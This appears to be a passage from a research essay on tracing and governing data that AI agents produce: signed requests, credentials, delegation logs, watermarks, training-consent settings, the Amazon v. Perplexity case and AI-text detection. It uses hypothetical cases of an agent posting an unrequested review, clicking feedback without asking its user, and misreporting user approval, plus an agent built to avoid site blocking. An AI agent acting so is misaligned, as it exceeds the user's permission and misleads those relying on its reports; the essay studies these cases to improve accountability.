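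The identifier proves that several requests came through one account at one site. It keeps people who read only the security logs from seeing the username or matching Ana's accounts across sites, but the site's operator knows its own customers and can presumably work out which identifier belongs to whom.

The string also marks an account rather than a person. A couple may share an account, and Ana may have two. Because the string depends on the username, it should be the same whether Ana or her agent signs in. It would show that an agent acted in her account only when combined with a platform's signature. The two together would be enough to group her agent's forty page views under one customer, if the agent signed in before it started looking.

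### Proof without a name

Anonymous credentials let a visitor prove one fact without revealing the rest. With Privacy Pass, an attester checks something, such as whether Ana's browser can solve a challenge. An issuer that trusts the attester then supplies tokens, and the browser submits one when a site asks. The issuer can sign a token without seeing it. In the version based on RSA, a common signature system, the issuer has a public modulus N, a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. The browser turns its token into a number m, picks a random r, and sends m·r^e. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns m^d·r, with all arithmetic modulo N. The browser divides by r to get m^d, which is a valid signature on m. When a site later receives m and m^d, even the issuer can't tell whose they are.

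This anonymity makes a token hard to take back. Cloudflare notes that if a client receives 100 tokens and starts misbehaving after the first few, nobody can cancel the rest. Cloudflare is helping to develop newer credentials that would let visitors prove they have a good history with a site without revealing who they are. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are reportedly developing a protocol called PACT to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*).

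Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply similar cryptography to bots. An organisation they call an anchor vets each bot and issues an endorsement. The bot then gives the site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid endorsement and reveals nothing else about it. The site can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it can't use the credential to block a particular bot, link one bot's visits to each other or audit what a bot did. Rescorla and Barnes intend these restrictions to make it harder for sites to discriminate between bots.

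If an anchor vets only bots, its credential shows that a machine made the request but doesn't identify the operator, model or user. A trainer could separate this traffic from human traffic but couldn't tell whether a million page views came from one model or from fifty.

Personhood credentials prove that the holder is a real person who has only one such credential from that issuer. The issuer checks the person once, perhaps against a passport or at an office. The person can then use a different pseudonym on each site, so sites can't link their accounts, but each site can still refuse a second account from the same person. A seller who wanted praise from two hundred accounts on one site would need two hundred people's credentials.

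If Ana let her agent present her personhood credential, the review site would learn that one real person stood behind the account, but not whether she had written, read or even known about the review. People can also lend or sell credentials. A personhood credential therefore helps count people, but a trainer who took it as proof that a person produced the data would accept the unrequested five stars as Ana's opinion.

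Cloudflare sums up the choice between such systems as a trilemma: "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two." A decentralised system has no central body that decides who takes part, and in an accountable one the consequences of misbehaviour follow whoever misbehaved. The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous, so a visitor can return to a site that blocked them by making a new account. A "log in with" button makes visitors accountable but lets a third party see which sites they visit. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs somebody to write and enforce rules. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that provides both anonymity and accountability for the same party.

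This pattern is plausible but may not always hold, because accountability comes in degrees. A bot that stays anonymous but can't exceed its request limit is accountable for one kind of abuse. The pressure to centralise does seem real. Rescorla and Barnes observe that bots will want a few credentials that work nearly everywhere, which is easiest if there are few anchors. Cloudflare wants all three properties, but admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build a decentralised version.

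Cloudflare also warns about its own project: "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A site that now asks for a solved challenge could later ask for an approved device or an Apple or Google account, which would shut out people with old phones or unusual software. Cloudflare responds that sites already demand logins and block shared connections, and that asking openly for proof is better than covertly fingerprinting a visitor's device. Its proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still reach the web. If access requires approval from certain manufacturers, it says, the work should stop.

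Trainers could add to the pressure to get a credential, without blocking anybody, by accepting only data that comes with one. People who lack a credential could still browse, but recommendations would stop reflecting what they choose. Meunier and Major rightly say that a request without a signature is no evidence that the sender is human, automated or hiding anything. A policy should likewise record "unknown" when proof is missing.

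### What the user permitted

None of these methods records what a user asked for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a credential that does. The user issues it to the agent, and it lists the agent's identity, its properties, and the permissions the user has granted. The design extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the systems behind many "log in with" buttons. The paper also outlines a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise rules that software can enforce and an auditor can check.

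Ana's credential might allow her agent to search for hotels and pay for one three-night stay in Lisbon. That would cover the booking but not the five-star rating, so a site that checked the credential could refuse the rating or label it. A platform's signature doesn't make this possible. But a permission only limits what the agent may do. The same credential would cover a hotel that Ana picked after an hour's thought and one that her agent booked without showing her. If she had allowed the agent to "handle my trip", the credential might have covered the rating too.

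Besides actions, Kühlewind and Birkholz would record prompts, approvals, refusals, each handover from one agent to another, and each change in permissions. An identifier shared by all the records would let an auditor follow a request from Ana's first message to the posted review. The auditor could then use her conversation with the agent to work out how much she had delegated, even without a separate entry for it. This would require close reading, since the "user approval" in one sample record only gives the agent access to a calendar and doesn't show that the user approved any particular event.

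An agent's account of itself is weak evidence, so in this design the user's software, the agent and the site each keep separate records, which an independent service can store. If the agent reports that Ana approved a review but her app has no record of the approval, comparing the two reveals the mismatch. Records can also include signed evidence of what software was running, which might confirm which model was used. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the scheme fails if all the parties collude or if a site refuses to record what happened.

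Such a record could also expose a great deal about users. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares visits to several airline websites with an instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction reveals far more than the visits, and somebody could piece it together if services shared an identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several remedies, including a different identifier for each service and a log that stores only a hash of the conversation. Even then, each log entry shows that something happened at a certain time.

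For most purposes, a trainer would need only the degree of delegation, not the conversation. The operator could label each action with that degree and keep the evidence for an auditor. This would protect Ana's privacy much better, but the trainer would have to trust the operator's labels between audits.

### False names and missing names

Signatures help only when agents use them and sites check them. Otherwise, attackers can pose as agents. Pogorelec reports figures from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots, on the 414,210 visits in which attackers posed as a well-known AI agent. All of them took place in one week of October 2026, targeted the marketplace's sign-in page, and failed. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. A trainer who relied on the agent's name alone would have collected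 data mostly from password thieves.

According to Pogorelec, a large telecom carrier's sites began to receive an unfamiliar stream of automated requests in September, one day after a big consumer company released a personal agent. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed the extra security check, read bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. The speed of a browser update showed that they were not ordinary customers' browsers. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated a whole fleet of browsers. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic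 continue.

Web Bot Auth could prevent the fraud at the marketplace, because attackers can copy an agent's name but not its private key. It wouldn't help with agents that don't sign their requests. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that sites like eBay try to block agents and that people look for ways around the blocks. Those people have a reason to prefer agents that don't sign.

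Cequence advises sites to watch what a session does and to save extra checks for payments and account changes, which is sensible for security. The clue from the browser update worked on a large fleet, but it would not reveal a single agent running on Ana's own laptop. Behaviour also can't show whether the customer or the agent chose the phone in the cart.

### After the text goes online

Suppose Ana's agent signs the request that posts her review. The site verifies the signature, saves the text in its database and builds a page from it whenever someone wants to read the review. A crawler that fetches the page weeks later receives the text but not the signed request. If the signature still exists, it is only in the site's private logs.

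Printing the signature beside the review wouldn't help much. To check it later, a reader would also need the parts of the original request that the signature covered and the public key that was valid at the time, and operators are supposed to remove expired keys. The sample key in Meunier and Major's draft is valid for 30 days. Without the optional digest, even a successful check would not connect the signature to the review's text. The simplest remedy is for the site to label the published review with the result of its own check. The crawler can copy that label, and the trainer can trust it as far as it trusts the site.

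Alternatively, the operator can sign the text itself. It would write a statement with the five entries, add a hash of the review and sign both together. The C2PA standard for images and other media works on this principle. The signed metadata proves that the operator vouched for exactly this text and these entries, and it can be checked for years if the operator keeps its old public keys available. It can restore the whole record, including the degree of delegation, although the signature doesn't prove that the entries are true. The metadata is also easy to lose, because copying and pasting the review leaves it behind and many crawlers keep only the plain text. If the site corrects even one comma, the hash no longer matches.

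A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the choice of words. In one common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

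Unmarked text of n words should contain about n/2 green words, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For a 300-word review, that is 150 green words with a standard deviation of about 9. If the watermark raises the share to 60%, the review will have about 180, which only about one in 3,800 unmarked reviews would reach. If Ana rewrites half of the review, the expected count falls to 165, which about one in 24 unmarked reviews would reach. In a 30-word comment, the watermark produces about 18 green words instead of 15, and about one in seven unmarked comments would have at least 18.

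A watermark can therefore restore part of the record for long texts that nobody has edited much. It points to the model whose key fits, but the basic version contains nothing about the user, the time or the degree of delegation. The trainer also needs the key or access to a detector, which other developers may not provide. Watermarking depends on the model having some freedom to choose words, so a review that Ana dictated and her agent posted word for word would have no watermark. That is the right result for a trainer who wants to know who wrote the text, but it means a missing watermark can't show that no agent took part.

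Clicks and star ratings contain no text to mark, but the site can record them in its own logs and save the result of a signature check, the account's pseudonym and any label from the operator next to each one. If the site passes those logs to a trainer, it has to include the added columns.

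## Whose permission covers what an agent reads and does

With good records, a trainer can tell which clicks an agent made and how much its user decided. The trainer must still determine whether it may use the session, because much of what a session contains doesn't belong to the user. Ana's agent read forty hotel pages, many with reviews by earlier guests. If it also opened an email from her sister to check the dates, a developer that saves the session for training saves that email along with the pages and reviews.

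| What the session contains | Whose permission is at stake |
|---|---|
| Ana's instructions and her agreement to the hotel | Ana's |
| Descriptions and photos on the booking site | The site's, and that of any hotel that supplied them |
| Reviews by earlier guests | The guests', and the site's as far as they licensed it to reuse their words |
| The email about dates | Her sister's |
| The agent's notes on what it read | Ana's, and that of anyone whose words the notes repeat |

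Copyright law allows some uses without permission, so a developer may not legally need all of these permissions, but Ana can give only her own.

### Permission to act and permission to train

Ana let her agent read pages and sign in to sites because she wanted a room. To find one, the agent usually has to send what it sees to the developer's servers, so her permission has to cover that much. Training happens after the errand, mainly benefits the developer and its other customers, and is hard to undo. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps data for five years if a user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but doesn't change models already trained on it.

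Ana's request for a room doesn't give the developer permission to train on the booking. A developer could reply that agents get better at booking hotels by learning from real bookings, including failed ones, and that Ana benefits the next time she travels. That is a good reason to ask her for permission.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a training setting that is separate from the request itself. Their rules for personal accounts differ in the details:

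| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | New users choose when they sign up | On for Free, Plus and Pro until the user turns it off |
| What a browsing agent sees | Data collected through Claude for Chrome follows the user's choice | Website information follows the user's data settings |
| Coding agents | Coding sessions follow the same choice as chats | Extra context from Codex, the coding agent, has its own setting |
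| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | May bring the whole conversation into training | May do so even after the user has opted out |
| Another exception | Conversations flagged for safety review | Sessions in certain security programs, such as Daybreak |
| Business accounts and the API | Outside the consumer rule | Excluded by default |

Most of the Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and most of the other column comes from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Other companies use the API to build products on a model. If a travel start-up built Ana's agent on one of these APIs, the exclusion limits what the model's developer does with her session, but the start-up's own terms govern what the start-up does with it.

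OpenAI's training switch is on by default, which makes the setting weaker evidence of permission. Few Habermolt users ever changed what their agents had submitted for them, and people probably change a training switch about as rarely. OpenAI described the switch in two ways on its help page for *ChatGPT agent*, a product it has since withdrawn. In one place, it wrote that it would use Plus and Pro users' data, including screenshots, to improve its models "if you've opted in". In another, it wrote that staff might use sessions for this purpose unless the user had opted out. The second description is the accurate one, because the switch starts on.

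The agent's screenshots showed whatever was in its browser window, which could include other people's messages. OpenAI did not capture screenshots while the user had taken control to type a password, and it did not train on them if the user had turned the switch off. ChatGPT's current agent uses a browser on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the same data settings apply to information from the websites the agent uses, presumably still including screenshots.

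Anthropic protects third parties a little more, though unevenly. It excludes from training the raw content that Claude reads through connectors, which link it to services such as Google Drive. If Claude fetches a document from Ana's Drive through a connector, the document stays out of training unless somebody copies it into the conversation. If Claude for Chrome opens the same document in a browser tab, the text seems to fall under "data collected when using Claude for Chrome", which Anthropic may use if Ana allows training. The document's other authors haven't given permission in either case. The exclusion also covers only raw content, so Claude's summary of the document is presumably part of the chat and open to training. A better rule would depend on who wrote the text and would treat both routes the same.

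Anthropic also uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. These tools can remove a card number, but they are less likely to detect that a paragraph about a divorce came from a user's sister.

OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates a response, even if the user has opted out of training. That is defensible when a person clicks the button, although many people probably don't know that a rating covers the whole conversation. Neither company's rule addresses feedback given by an agent. Suppose Ana has turned training off, and her agent uses ChatGPT through her account and clicks the thumbs-up without asking her. As OpenAI words its rule, that click could let the company train on the conversation despite Ana's opt-out. A training data policy should let feedback override an opt-out only if the user gave that feedback or specifically approved it.

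### The rule that OpenAI made for Atlas

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Users could let OpenAI train on the pages they browsed by turning on the "Include web browsing" setting, which was off by default. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that it would not train on pages that had opted out of GPTBot, even if the user had opted in.

GPTBot is the crawler that collects web pages for training OpenAI's models. A site can refuse it with two lines in its robots.txt file, one naming GPTBot and the other listing the parts of the site it should not visit. The file is only a request, and it covers only the crawlers it names. By itself, it has no effect on a customer's browser, which has to open the page for the customer to read it.

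Without the Atlas rule, that difference would have given OpenAI a second way to collect text from sites that refuse its crawler, GPTBot. For example, a newspaper might refuse GPTBot and keep its articles behind a paywall. Ana subscribes and has agreed to let OpenAI train on her data. Her agent signs in, opens an article and sends its text to OpenAI. OpenAI then has the text with Ana's permission, even though the newspaper refused to give it to GPTBot.

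A single subscriber wouldn't matter much, but a popular agent has many subscribers. If an archive holds M articles and agents open n articles in total at random, they miss a share of about e^(−n/M). With 100,000 articles and 10,000 subscribers whose agents each open 30, n/M is 3 and the developer gets about 95% of the archive. Real readers often choose the same popular stories, so the true share would be lower, but those stories are probably the ones the newspaper most wants to protect.

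The Atlas rule closes this route by applying a site's opt-out to its pages, however they reach the developer. Before training, the developer checks the address of each saved page against the site's opt-out and drops the text if the site has refused. Ana's agent can still read her the article. The rule also removes the incentive to build a browser just to collect pages from sites that have opted out.

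Sites also benefit when they can admit agents without supplying training data. A hotel site may welcome an agent that brings a paying guest but not want the hotel's descriptions used to train a language model. If admitting the agent means giving up the text for training, the site can protect the text only by blocking the agent and losing the guest.

The rule had gaps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* help page, web content that a user attached to a chat through the sidebar followed the ordinary chat setting, and OpenAI did not say whether the GPTBot exclusion also applied there. The rule also treated any site that had not blocked GPTBot as having given permission, so a small site whose owner had never heard of GPTBot got no protection. Nor does a site's permission cover the other people whose information an agent might read. A review platform can allow GPTBot without asking each reviewer,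 and no robots.txt file records what Ana's sister would permit.

OpenAI has since retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). Its help page for the cloud browser says each website can decide whether to admit the agent, but doesn't repeat the GPTBot rule. OpenAI may still apply the rule, but publishers can't rely on a promise made for a discontinued product. Other developers should adopt the rule and extend it to attached pages and screenshots. To do so, they need to store each piece of saved text with the address it came from.

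### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried to keep an agent out of its store altogether, which goes further than refusing a crawler. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not authorised in the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

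The case seemed likely to settle whose permission counts, because the customers had agreed and Amazon had objected. In March 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and barred the Assistant from its site while the case continued. The court found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation, even with the customers' permission. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that a user's consent may not be enough once a site has expressly revoked access.

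On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out that order without deciding whose permission prevails. The anti-hacking law punishes someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's. Comet runs on the customer's machine. The Assistant takes screenshots there and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers with the help of "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". If Perplexity had not accessed them, it didn't matter under this law whether it had permission.

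EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as legally and technically correct. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent to shop. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents over 2,200 US publishers, had argued on the other side that a customer who types a password does not give a third party the site's permission, and that publishers need the anti-hacking law to enforce their paywalls. The court's answer depends on whose computer sent the request, so it does not resolve the publishers' concern.

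For the same reason, the ruling may not protect other agents. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers, and Muse also browses from a server. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry greater legal risk. The court left open whether the developer might be the one accessing the site if it controls its agent more closely or if its servers contact the site directly.

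The ruling is also preliminary and concerns Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far. The Ninth Circuit left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on what those servers did.

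Amazon has meanwhile turned to contract law. It began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The appeals court had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through such terms. Contract claims can be effective, and Ropes & Gray point to the case of hiQ, which copied public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit on the hacking law, but a district court later found it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

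So a user's permission is not yet a general answer to a site's objection. For an agent built like Comet, it has been enough to protect the developer under the anti-hacking laws, at least for now. It doesn't release users from terms they accepted. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, whom Amazon may now be able to sue instead. He sees no easy solution, because people can't be expected to research their permission to visit every site, yet Amazon stated its wishes clearly.

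### What the case leaves open about training

A win for either side would not settle whether a developer may train on what an agent saw. The Assistant's screenshots of Amazon's pages go to Perplexity's servers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the court found that receiving those screenshots does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The court did not consider what Perplexity may do with the screenshots afterwards.

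Amazon raised the matter before it sued. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect shopping histories and other sensitive data from customers who visit Amazon or other sites. This is an opponent's description of the terms, and a right to collect data doesn't prove that Perplexity trains on it. But the appeals court's reasoning would be little help to a developer that did. When the Assistant opens a product page, one can plausibly say that the customer opened it with the software's help. A developer that trains a model on a million saved screenshots chooses the data and starts the training without any customer taking part, so it can't attribute the decision to its users.

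A site that lets an agent in has not also given permission to train on what the agent reads and does there. If Amazon let in every agent, it would only have agreed to let them shop. A policy should therefore record permission to enter and permission to train separately. Signed requests help only with permission to enter.

### Where agent data goes in public disclosures

Two laws require developers to disclose information about their training data, but neither has a category for data made by delegated agents, so the disclosures may not show outsiders how much of this data developers use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training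 datasets.

The EU template sorts data mostly by how the developer obtained it. Its headings include public datasets, datasets from third parties, data crawled from the web, user data and synthetic data. If the developer of Ana's agent trains on her session, the session counts as user data because it came from her use of the developer's service. Her review becomes web data once a crawler copies it. A model wrote nearly all of the review, but it doesn't count as synthetic because that heading is for data that a developer generates, or has someone else generate, for training. The same four paragraphs would count as synthetic if the developer had used its own model to generate them for training.

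AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they use synthetic data generation, which it defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition doesn't cover an agent booking a room or posting a review. Developers must also describe the sources or owners of their datasets and disclose whether these contain personal information, but the law has no separate category for user data, and a developer could comply fully without mentioning agents.

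The EU template also gives sites less information about pages collected through users' agents than about crawled pages. For crawled data, a large developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took, so a newspaper has some chance of finding itself there. Pages from agents count as user data, which requires no such list. A developer that trained on them could disclose everything the template calls for, and the newspaper would still not learn that its articles were used. Developers could fix this voluntarily by reporting agent sessions separately and listing the sites whose pages appear in them most often.

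## Posts and comments written through agents

A developer who never sees Ana's session can still get her review from a crawled copy of the page. Developers discard most crawled data before pretraining, so a policy on agent-written posts depends partly on how many of those posts remain after this filtering.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues measured this for comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They worried about propagandists who plant claims in comment sections, but the filters they tested don't account for who wrote a comment or why, so the results also apply to honest agents.

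### From a comment section to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in saved copies with their own texts, averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the copies through the published cleaning steps for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train an open family of language models called Olmo.

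Cleaning starts with a program that extracts the readable text from a page's code and removes menus and other clutter. This program kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Filters then keep or reject each page as a whole, and 5.5% of the pages passed all of them. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about a 0.13% chance that an attempt to comment on a random crawled page puts text into the corpus. For comparison, 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

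A comment that an agent has already posted on a crawled page faces only extraction and filtering, so its chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or roughly 4%. For a million such comments, the steps work out like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Comments left |
|---|---|---|
| On pages the crawler copied | | 1,000,000 |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 719,000 |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 207,000 |
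| English only | 40.4% | 84,000 |
| Quality score | 47.1% | 39,000 |

Pages with their original comments passed the filters a little more often, at 7.2%. At that rate, about 52,000 out of a million comments would reach the corpus. Comments on English pages should get through at a higher rate than either figure, because the English filter mostly removes pages in other languages. If the remaining filters remove English pages at the same rate as other pages, nearly 100,000 out of a million comments would get through.

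These rough numbers describe one pipeline, and large AI companies may crawl and filter differently. Inserting text into saved pages also bypasses the moderators and spam filters that would have removed some of it from a live site. Comments on the same page tend to be kept or dropped together, so a pipeline could include nearly all of a million comments on a few big sites, or almost none. The numbers don't cover sites that block crawlers or require a login.

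Most filters of this kind probably judge whole pages and don't separate an article from the comments below it. If an agent comments under a good article, the quality score presumably mostly reflects the article.

### How much web text AI already writes

Agents are posting comments on a web that already contains a lot of AI-written text. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English websites as the Internet Archive first saved them and ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 articles and averages the results of three detectors.

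Both of those studies count new material. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the AI-generated share of all crawlable pages, old and new, from 5.1 million pages in many languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, did the same for English pages.

| Study | What it counts | Share with AI text |
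|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35%, including AI-assisted text |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% mainly AI-written |
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, August 2026 | About 24% (32.8% of English-only pages) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% (over a third of dated pages published since ChatGPT) |

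Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share among all pages has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because the share among all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. Graphite did not test its detectors on drafts that people had edited. It also advises companies on how to show up in AI search, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out, so it has a stake in the subject, though it would not obviously benefit from a higher or lower number.

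The gap between 10% and 32.8% is harder to explain, because both teams used the same free detector, Open Pangram, on English pages from Common Crawl. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected their share for the detector's errors. A simple version of that correction is (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate). Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT, and it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text in the tests that Visokay and colleagues relied on. With those rates, the formula raises Pew's 10% to only about 13%.

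The teams also chose different cut-offs for what counts as AI text. Pew Research Center set its cut-off to match Pangram's commercial product, according to its methodology. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap these choices explain, so a trainer should plan for anything from a tenth to a third of English pages to be AI text.

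None of these studies measures comments, so the share that comes from delegated agents is still unknown. Visokay and colleagues score a page of comments as a single document and exclude individual posts, comments and reviews because current detectors are unreliable on short passages. The studies also don't distinguish an agent that writes for one user from a company that publishes thousands of pages to attract advertising.

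### What detectors get wrong

If a post has no record of its origin, a trainer who wants to treat AI text differently has to rely on a detector. The best detectors are now very accurate on long texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each identified 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the main finding is that general-purpose models now match Pangram's detector.

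Those documents averaged 751 words, but most comments are far shorter. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted were shorter than that on average.

Cost is another obstacle. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to check, so checking one snapshot would cost about $43 million with the first or $600 million with the second. A trainer will more likely use a small, free detector, which makes more mistakes. On pages from before 2022, which almost certainly contain no modern AI text, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language.

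Some detectors often wrongly flag text by people who write in a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. Professional human editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero, another leading commercial detector, so the results don't show that every detector is biased, but they are a reason to check a detector on such writers' text before using it.

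Even good detectors have trouble with assisted writing. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. On abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but they flagged 64% and 38% of the improved versions, respectively. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, they flagged 80% and 49% of the improved versions. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written versions through a tool that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

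The improved abstracts still reported the scientists' own research, though the detectors were right in one sense, since a model had changed the wording. A trainer who drops flagged text loses that research. How a policy treats in-between labels also matters a lot. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results also counted as AI.

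A more useful test would identify where a text's content came from. Desai and colleagues had models judge this separately from the wording. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas correctly about 97% of the time, and 99% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written the prose. This result suggests that an outsider can sometimes make a good guess about what a user contributed, though Zerhoudi and colleagues may be right that no outsider can prove it.

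It is less clear that such a guess would work on Ana's review. Many of the test documents with human ideas and AI prose were complete human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, so nearly all their content came from a person. Ana supplied only two facts, so if the review also calls the breakfast room charming, a model would have to work out whether she said so or her agent made it up.

### Drop, keep or label

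A filter that keeps or drops whole pages can't remove one agent's comment without also removing the article and everyone else's comments. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction tools could handle comments separately from the main text, which would let a trainer remove only the agent's comment. Detection would still miss disguised agent text and flag people who openly asked an agent to tidy their prose.

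Keeping all posts written through agents preserves the facts in them but also gives a model more AI prose to copy. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors. However, they found that websites with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. A model trained on many agent-written hotel reviews might therefore learn to sound cheerful even when describing problems such as street noise.

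Text worded by AI can still make good training data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) used language models to rephrase good web pages in various styles and formats for pretraining, and the results beat other public collections of synthetic text. Rephrasing pages dense with information worked better than adding new low-quality text. Ana's agent did roughly the opposite when it turned two facts into four paragraphs.

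With labels, a trainer could keep the facts in agent-written posts and try to avoid the agents' style. The trainer puts a short marker before each text, such as one for "written by a person" and another for "written by an agent from a user's notes". During pretraining, the model learns to predict the words that follow each marker, so it learns to connect the agents' style with the agents' marker. When people later use the model, the developer supplies the marker for human writing. Ideally the model can still report a fact from an agent's post, such as that a street is loud, without writing like an agent.

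Developers have trained models with markers for a text's genre or website, and those models can write in the marked style on request. This shows that markers can control style, but there seems to be no published test, with agent-written posts, of whether a fact learned under one marker reliably comes up under another. Graf and colleagues propose flagging text from pages where anyone can post without signing in, or giving it less influence, but they did not test either idea. A good experiment would train two models on the same posts, one with markers and one without, then test both on facts that appear only in the agents' posts and compare how they write.

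A trainer can also include an agent's comment as context without training the model to predict the comment's words. If a person replies, the trainer trains the model to predict only the reply. This avoids direct imitation of the agent, but the model learns little from an agent's comment that nobody answers.

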